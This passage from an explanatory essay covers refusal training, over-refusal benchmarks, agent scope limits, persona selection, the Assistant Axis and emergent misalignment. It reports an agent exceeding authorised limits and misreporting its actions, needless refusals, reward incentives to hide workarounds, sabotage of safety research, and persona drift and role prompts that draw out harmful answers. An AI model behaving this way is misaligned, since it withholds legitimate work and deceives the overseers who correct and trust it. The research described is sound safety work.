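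In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B refused 13% of the harmful requests. Chatbot transcripts are an unlikely source of these refusals because the model's training corpus, the Pile, predates the spread of chatbots. With a longer prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, but many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help, which people often write online. Chatbot text probably makes a base model's refusals more frequent and fluent, but a model can learn some form of refusal without it.

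### Recognition, prediction and policy

When people say that a model "knows" not to help with a crime, they may mean any of these:

- It recognises harm, so its activations or answers distinguish a request for a way to embezzle money from a question about how auditors catch embezzlers.
- It predicts that a scrupulous speaker would decline.
- It has a dependable policy of declining as the assistant, however the user words the request and whichever tokens the program happens to sample.

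Base models refuse harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones, so they must already have much of the ability to recognise harm. Experiments by An and colleagues support this, since their models learned to refuse harmful requests from refusals alone. Base models also predict a refusal when the prompt suggests a speaker who would refuse. But pretraining doesn't teach them to refuse as a general rule. To continue a thriller about a fraud, for example, a model has to recognise the harm and still write the scene.

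Dependability is hard to achieve in a product with many users. If a model declines a certain dangerous request 90% of the time and ten people make that request independently, the chance that at least one of them gets an answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Training on refusals and preferences

The simplest way to train a model to refuse harmful requests is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of such requests paired with refusals. This can work with few examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals. The model then complied with only 2% of requests in each of two sets of harmful requests.

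Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals doesn't teach a model where the boundary lies between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. The loss falls whenever the refusal becomes more likely, whatever feature of the request the model relies on. If most training requests containing the word "kill" end in refusals, the word itself becomes a useful cue for predicting a refusal.

Preference training can correct this in principle, because a judge comparing a refusal with an answer to the same request can mark down needless refusals as well as harmful answers. But the reward model may learn the same crude cue. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless question about killing weeds 5% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the refusal one point above the answer. With β = 0.5, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a refusal by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability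 from 5% to 28%.

### Rules the model reasons over

Developers usually have written rules about what to refuse. In ordinary preference training, and in training with AI feedback, these rules only help to produce the labels. The model never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples, as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out. OpenAI's alternative, which it used for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the rules:

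1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant rules in the system prompt and have the model reason about a request before answering.
3. A second model, which can see the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and use SFT to train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
4. In RL, a reward model that can also see the rules scores new answers.

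The third step resembles Askell and colleagues' context distillation, because the model learns to behave as if the deleted text were still there. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful prompts designed to get around safety training and at answering harmless ones. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) also finds that reasoning models generally follow written specifications better than instruct models do. In its method, the model applies the helpfulness rules first, then the safety rules, and then checks its reasoning against all of them before answering.

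A model can learn to reason about safety rules and still break them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six instruct models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by reasoning models. They sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts that had produced an unsafe response on a single attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses often contained safety reasoning too.

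The trained model's activations on the unsafe responses were closer to those of the model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had a program choose the response on which the two models differed most. This reduced the rate of harmful answers by 28 to 35% on three safety tests, but scores also fell considerably, by about 8% on GSM8K and 11% on MMLU. Safety training seems to have left the old behaviour in place and made it less frequent. The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so the old behaviour doesn't come from pretraining alone.

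### Safe partial answers

All of these methods can still leave a model with only two options, to comply or to refuse. The choice is especially awkward for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 refused the prompt that sounded malicious and fully answered the other, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

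Their method, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. In RL, the reward for a response is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something else. The following scores are invented, for a question about how thieves steal cars.

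| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working method in full detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An overview with some usable details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A broad overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Adding the two scores would rate the working method almost as high as the flat refusal (1.0 and 1.1), whereas multiplying them gives it a score of zero. But multiplying also rates the overview with usable details above the flat refusal. If no fully safe and useful answer exists, or the model hasn't found one, this reward can push the model towards a mild violation. Multiplying the scores therefore depends heavily on a safety score close to zero for any detail that matters.

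OpenAI also had to change its rules. Its policy on crime used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make the harm substantially easier to carry out. A broad overview of car thieves' methods is now acceptable, but the model should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of the pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. In the automatic evaluation, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious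 requests about crime, though the researchers think these extra failures were mild.

GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, also made mistakes that were less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the training may not account for the whole difference. Other developers and researchers are taking similar approaches, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on refusals that include explanations and alternatives.

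### How the form of refusals causes over-refusal

Safety training can easily make a model refuse harmless requests by accident. After ordinary safety training, Kim and Kim's Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim suspected that the cause was the standard form of the training responses, which open with a stock refusal sentence and then give reasons. To test this, they trained models on the same requests and varied only the form of the safety responses. The table shows how often each resulting model complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

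| Form of the safety responses | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |

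Leaving out the refusal sentence nearly doubled compliance on XSTest. The model still did not help with most harmful requests, because it answered with the reasons against them. Naming the specific danger instead of referring to "such a request" raised compliance with harmless requests further, to 80% and 72%, while compliance with harmful ones was 4% and 5%.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where a friendly opening did almost as much damage as a refusal. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and once the model has written it, the rest of the familiar response becomes likely. A response that starts with reasons, by contrast, has to begin with something about the request.

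In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless questions about stealing stayed at 64%. But the effect also spread beyond the chosen word, as compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other words they chose.

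Using more safety data may also increase false refusals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, found that safety responses are much more repetitive than ordinary ones. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mixtures of the two, and its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture. A model that has seen no safety examples should not refuse 63% of harmless requests, so the increase is more believable than the absolute figures. The total number of examples was fixed, so adding safety data also meant training on fewer ordinary examples.

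### Why refusal rates can't measure safety

If half of the prompts in a test are harmful, a model that refuses exactly those prompts has the same 50% refusal rate as one that refuses half of the prompts at random. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so even a model that refuses few harmless requests can have mostly needless refusals. If one request in a thousand is harmful and a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, like the chat models in Kissane and colleagues' test, about 97% of its refusals are needless.

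*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how much released models differ. It used 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task for different proteins. In one set, the benign prompt concerns a human protein, the borderline prompt a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt a bacterial toxin. All the prompts are framed as legitimate research. The researchers gave each prompt five times to each of 19 models and used other language models to classify the responses.

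They also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three | Clearly harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
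| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate, but it refuses almost everything, including benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells dual-use prompts from benign ones by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. The difference, known as Youden's J, is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. Grok 4.20 scores highest, with 0.79, and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of dual-use prompts and scores 0.67. Opus 4.7 refused many more benign prompts, which lowered its score to 0.23.

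This score assumes that refusing the dual-use prompts is correct, which is debatable when they describe legitimate research. If we use the clearly harmful prompts instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92. The *RefusalBench* leaderboard ranks models by this second version, so its order differs from the paper's main ranking. It also lists the later Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts, although two of the three judges had changed by then. Which version of the score is better depends on which requests a model ought to refuse.

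Refusal rates also don't measure what a model writes when it doesn't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help with 64% of the dual-use prompts, which would count as compliance in a simple tally of refusals. Some of these answers may be good safe completions, and others may be harmful advice with a warning attached. Telling them apart requires judging the content, as OpenAI's study did with severity ratings.

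The refusal rates describe what a researcher would get from the service, but they can't show how much of that behaviour the model learned in training. For the clearly harmful prompts, all refusals from Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the surrounding service. On the main prompts, 99.8% of their refusals had the same reason code, which suggests that a filter or a few fixed templates were involved there too.

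### The limits of an agent's task

False refusals do more harm in long tasks, because a refusal at any step can stop the whole job. A model that needlessly refuses 3% of steps, independently of one another, will finish 86% of five-step jobs, while one that refuses 33% will finish only about 13%.

Agents also need to stay within what the user and the developer have authorised. Deleting a folder is routine if the user asked for it, but a serious breach if the user asked only for a list of the files. The command is the same in both cases, so a model can't learn the difference from examples of harmful text. It has to keep track of what it is authorised to do, and stop or ask when the task requires more.

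In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was bad at staying within authorised limits. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it would push ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this problem "scope authorization". The model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

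Rewards for finishing tasks could plausibly encourage both faults. Suppose an agent lacks a permission it needs. It earns nothing if it stops and reports this, and one point if it finishes the task by a workaround, unless the overseer notices, in which case it loses $c$ points. If the overseer notices with probability $d$, the expected reward for the workaround is

$$(1-d)-c\,d$$

This is positive when $d$ is less than $1/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, the workaround has a positive expected reward unless the overseer notices at least a quarter of such cases. The calculation is the same as for guessing under a penalty, with the chance of going unnoticed in place of the chance of being right. A misleading report lowers $d$, so the same reward can teach the agent to hide what it did. If a clear report of the missing permission earned 0.2 points, the overseer would need to notice only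 a fifth of the cases to remove the workaround's advantage.

Developers can enforce many limits in software instead of relying on training alone. An agent with a read-only database account can't change the data, however it interprets its instructions. Thaman used the same kind of restriction by removing access to the grader's files. But software can't enforce a limit stated only in the user's request, such as leaving a particular customer's records alone, until someone turns it into a permission.

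As with refusals, a single rate is not enough to measure this behaviour. An agent that asked permission before opening every file would never exceed its authority but would be almost useless. A fair test could use RefusalBench's matched design, with an agent given the same database repair twice, once with permission to change the data and once without.

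## Why assistant behaviour shifts with context and further training

An assistant that respects its safety limits in a short test may stop respecting them late in a long conversation, or after a customer fine-tunes it for another purpose. Researchers explain such shifts in two main ways. In the selection account, post-training selects one character from the many the model learned in pretraining, and new text or further training can change which one is selected. In the thin-layer account, which is related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training changes the model so little that later influences can easily undo it. Both accounts could be partly right, but they predict different failures. A change of character should bring several related traits at once, while the loss of a thin layer should leave a model that behaves like its base version.

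### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out the selection account in February 2026. Their persona selection model builds on the simulator view and makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example acts as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the assistant's response gain weight, and the others lose it.
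3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version of the assistant appears.
4. The assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves, so a good way to predict its behaviour is to ask what this character would do.

If $h$ is a hypothesis about the assistant, a training example with request $x$ and response $y$ changes its probability by Bayes' rule:

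$$P(h\mid x,y)=\frac{P(h)\,P(y\mid x,h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(y\mid x,h')}$$

A base model's guess about what kind of document it is continuing changes by the same rule, except that changes made by training are permanent. Under the persona selection model, the assistant can also learn new skills. For example, no character in the corpus knows the format Anthropic uses for tool calls, so post-training has to teach it, and the assistant becomes a character who knows it.

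Some of the evidence comes from models generalising in unexpected ways. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training contained no examples of it doing so.

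Assistants also behave like characters from their training text in ways that probably nobody rewarded. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

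The third kind of evidence comes from the model's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features, usually still work on a post-trained model when they were trained on its base version. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active both when the model faced a threat of shutdown and when it read stories about people panicking. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. Post-training mostly strengthened or weakened these directions, and most of the weakening happened at the DPO stage. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret, which would make the reuse of those features look more complete than it is.

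### Complications and doubts

Assistants also make mistakes that no person would make. Some have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then took the denial back. Certain meaningless strings of text can also disrupt a model's safety training. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the assistant, much as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write an expert who gets it wrong too. That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but if every unhuman failure counts as a poor portrayal, very little could refute the theory.

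In a coin-toss experiment, the assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The researchers wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on the toss: a harmless probability problem or a program for poisoning a city's water. They then had the model continue the user's report of the toss. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model gave each side about 50%.

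Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is and consider several possible explanations. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it resembles an operating system and has no goals beyond those of the characters it runs. Post-training might also produce a simple router that chooses among personas. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer those questions as Bob. Bob would be honest in saying "I don't know", but the answer would misrepresent what the network can recall.

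The theory also gives a reason to distinguish abstention from refusal in training data. If a system prompt is confidential, the assistant can decline to reveal it or claim not to know of one. Both replies keep the prompt secret, but the second is false, so training on it should favour a character more willing to lie.

### Goals and habits that come from rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour even in a network that has no characters to draw on. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues therefore think that longer and more intensive post-training might make assistants less like personas, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025, when such training grew a lot.

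A commenter on their post drew on the scenario *AI 2027* to argue that heavy RL would distort the assistant rather than replace it with another character. Under pressure to complete tasks, for example, its concept of honesty might shift until convenient wording no longer counted as dishonest. After enough of these changes, the assistant might not resemble anyone in the corpus.

Another rival theory, the behavioural selection model, holds that training favours whichever motivations produce the rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that training would favour: wanting reward or something closely tied to it, wanting some later result that depends on developers deploying the model, and a patchwork of other motives that happens to produce the rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current misalignment,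 though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly looks like a drive to perform well in training and evaluations.

Models' exploitation of flawed graders fits this theory well, but it could also come from a character who cheats. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motivations can produce very similar behaviour in training but very different results after release. It also acknowledges that the theory leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motivations.

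The best-documented habit from RL is GPT-5.1's frequent mention of goblins and gremlins, which staff began to notice after launch, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality as in responses with it. The corpus surely includes writers who like goblins, so the reward strengthened an existing habit. Its spread is a problem for any simple version of the selection account, since a habit rewarded in one persona should have stayed there. The thin-layer account doesn't explain the spread either, because the habit came from post-training and not from a return to the base model.

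### The Assistant Axis

If the assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among them inside the network. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They listed 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model judged whether each response really expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't.
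3. For each role, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses. They did the same for responses the model gave as itself.
4. They searched for the directions along which these averages varied most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's default self lay almost at the very end of it, but well inside the range on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly as

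$$a=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation for the default assistant, $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. The position of a response on the axis measures how much the model is operating as its usual assistant.

To find out whether the axis predates post-training, the researchers took it from instruct models and added it to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When these models completed openings such as "My job is to", their completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helping professions, and away from religious callings. The base models already had a direction for helpful people, and post-training apparently added the idea of being an AI to it. This is good evidence for the selection account, because there is no obvious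 reason why a thin layer of new behaviour would line up with a direction that already separated roles such as consultant and ghost.

### Drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues next tracked the models through conversations of up to 15 turns in which other language models played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They moved most in response to messages in which the user asked the model to reflect on its own nature, demanded descriptions of its experience, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

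The latest message affected where the assistant's next response fell on the axis more than the length of the conversation did. The message's content explained 53 to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved from the previous one. Ordinary requests could also bring the assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an unethical information broker. It returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions about investing, and then refused a harmful request in half of the samples.

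Distance from the assistant end made harmful answers more likely but did not guarantee them. The correlation between a response's position and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In a longer conversation, Qwen eventually assured a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

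The researchers could prevent much of this by setting a minimum position on the axis:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along that axis, and $\tau$ is the minimum position. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $2v$ to $h$. If the position is already above 5, $h$ stays the same. The method, applied at several layers of Qwen and Llama, cut harmful responses to prompts that assigned a harmful role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

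Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. The thin-layer account predicts this looseness. But the models drifted towards other recognisable characters, such as a devoted companion or a mystic, rather than towards writing quiz lists and forum threads, which fits the selection account better. The users were simulated, and none of the models was a leading one or used extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how often current products drift.

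### Instructions that fade or conflict

Instructions can also lose influence while the assistant remains in character. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, who gave models a persona in the system prompt and found that they kept to it significantly less well within a few turns. Li and colleagues attribute this to attention decay, in which the network gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A 200-token system prompt makes up two-thirds of the text when the user's first message has 100 tokens. After 20 turns of 300 tokens, it makes up about 3%. Attention doesn't follow these shares exactly, but it is similarly spread over more text. The effect favours neither account, because any instruction far back in a long text would lose influence, whoever the speaker was.

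A different problem arises when two instructions conflict. For example, a shop's system prompt may restrict the assistant to questions about its products, but a user asks for help with an essay. The pretraining loss doesn't give the system prompt priority, and in ordinary documents a later instruction often replaces an earlier one. Developers therefore have to teach the model a ranking, usually with their own safety rules first, the system prompt second and the user third. They can use dialogues with conflicting instructions and either fine-tune the model on responses that follow the higher-ranking instruction or reward it for producing them. The training also needs dialogues without a real conflict, or the model may learn to ignore harmless requests that the system prompt doesn't mention.

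Lu and colleagues' results include one such conflict, between system prompts and safety training. Without a system prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. When a system prompt first assigned them a character likely to comply, the rate was between 65 and 89%. The models usually followed the system prompt, although safety rules should rank above it. They kept more of their trained identity when given innocent roles. For example, a model told that it was a lawyer would typically offer legal advice while still describing itself as a language model.

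### Emergent misalignment

Further training can change an assistant's behaviour for longer than a prompt can. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report a similar case, in which a Claude model trained to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research.

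The effect disappears if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. The model learns to write essentially the same code in both cases, so the thin-layer account would predict similar damage, since it holds that any contrary training wears the layer away. The selection account explains the difference, because a programmer who supplies bad code on request is following instructions. The calculation below uses invented numbers to apply Bayes' rule to a single training example.

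| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 22.7% |
| Careless programmer | 9.9% | 30% | 75.0% |
| Malicious programmer | 0.1% | 90% | 2.3% |

If the user asks for the flaw, all three characters would add it about equally often, and the probabilities stay as they were.

One commenter objected that careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so supporters could also have called it a success for the theory if the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless. Marks and colleagues replied that much of the training code looks deliberate. About a sixth of the examples, for instance, open a file to every user for no reason. The researchers also said that the theory predicts only an increase in malice over the original model. The table shows such an increase, with malice becoming 23 times as likely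 even though carelessness remains the better explanation.

Taken literally, though, the formula overstates the change. Each further example would triple the odds of malice against carelessness, so after five examples malice would be more likely than carelessness. The real models were trained on far more examples, yet openly malicious answers were still quite rare. Bayes' rule seems to predict the direction of the change better than its size.

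Studies of the networks support the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model of GPT-4o. This feature was more effective than any other at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

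In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Adjusting single features could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model back almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

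In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow training varied widely from one test question to the next. The activations that a question produced before that training, in either the base or the instruct model, partly predicted how misaligned the later answer would be. We would expect less variation if the training had simply replaced the assistant with a single villainous character. The misaligned models' scores also usually differed from the base model's in both average and spread, so the training had not just returned the models to the base model's behaviour.

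### Hidden traits and human characters

The same commenter argued that predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations after the fact. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested one. If the assistant's possible characters come from pretraining, a base model should be able to recognise them in the assistant's writing. Amram told Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpful and honest, had it answer everyday moral dilemmas, and removed every answer that looked suspicious. The base model then scored each remaining answer $x$ to a question $q$ by

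$$\Lambda(x)=\log\frac{P_{\text{harm}}(x\mid q)}{P_{\text{ordinary}}(x\mid q)}$$

where $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the base model's probability for the answer in a transcript that opens by describing an assistant who secretly wants to do harm, and $P_{\text{ordinary}}$ is its probability in one that describes an ordinary assistant. A score of 0.7 means that the answer is about twice as likely from the first assistant.

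One answer contains little information, but summing the scores of 30 answers separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. Neither the instruct model itself nor GPT-4.1 could tell the answers apart when Amram asked them to, scoring 0.36 and 0.48 respectively. This supports the selection account, though the hidden character came from a prompt and not from training. When the models wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice, the method could not distinguish a secret wish to do harm from a secret wish for friendship.

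*Story Imprinting* (2026) is harder to fit into the theory. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

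The trait transferred to the assistant even though every story was about humans and was written at a user's request. By the reasoning that explains the requested insecure code, such stories should be almost no evidence of the assistant's own character. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

The assistant still picked up quirks more often from characters who resembled it. In stories with two types of adviser who had different quirks, it more often picked up the helpful adviser's quirk than the dismissive one's. When the only difference was the university on the adviser's mug or sweatshirt, it showed the quirk of advisers from places like Yale in 49.6% of conversations and that of advisers from less prestigious universities in 21.7%. So the network does seem to represent the assistant as similar to certain human characters,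 as the selection account requires. But training changes those similar characters together, even when it contains no evidence about which of them the assistant is. The effect may be smaller in practice, since transfer in a base model was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

### Harmless fine-tuning and safety scores

Most customers who fine-tune an assistant just want it to do a particular job. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. This supports the thin-layer account less clearly than it appears to, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four instruct models on harmless tasks, put 1,840 unsafe requests to them, and had Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier,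 judge the replies. The table gives the share of replies it judged harmful, for the version of each model that did best at its new task.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original instruct model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Maths word problems | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
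| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Llama 3.2 1B became less safe on every task, while Qwen3 4B became much safer on three of the four. The two alarming figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, come from training on multiple-choice questions, where the right response is a single letter. The researchers read some of the replies and found that models trained on such restricted formats often answered unsafe requests in the same format, for example with only the letter "C". The classifier marked many of these replies as unsafe, although they gave no harmful help and showed a loss of ability rather than of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety.

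Safety tests can conflict even when the model's replies are coherent. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B became safer on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Results also depend on the judge, since a classifier that detects compliance will count a safe, informative answer as a failure to refuse.

Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes over the data and then recovered. The researchers don't know why it recovered. This pattern also doesn't fit a simple account of safety as a thin layer that further training wears away, because safety should then keep getting worse. A change of character doesn't explain the result either, because learning to answer science questions with a letter doesn't suggest malice.

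The repair method SafeLoRA provides a more direct test of the thin-layer idea. It uses the difference between the parameters of a base model and its aligned version to correct fine-tuning updates that depart too far from that difference. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths problems, the method cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. We would expect this if safety behaviour occupied a small, separate part of the changes made in post-training. But for Qwen3 8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and raised harmful replies from 5.7% to 6.6% even at its safest setting, so safety behaviour isn't equally easy to separate in every model.

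## Putting assistant behaviour into pretraining data

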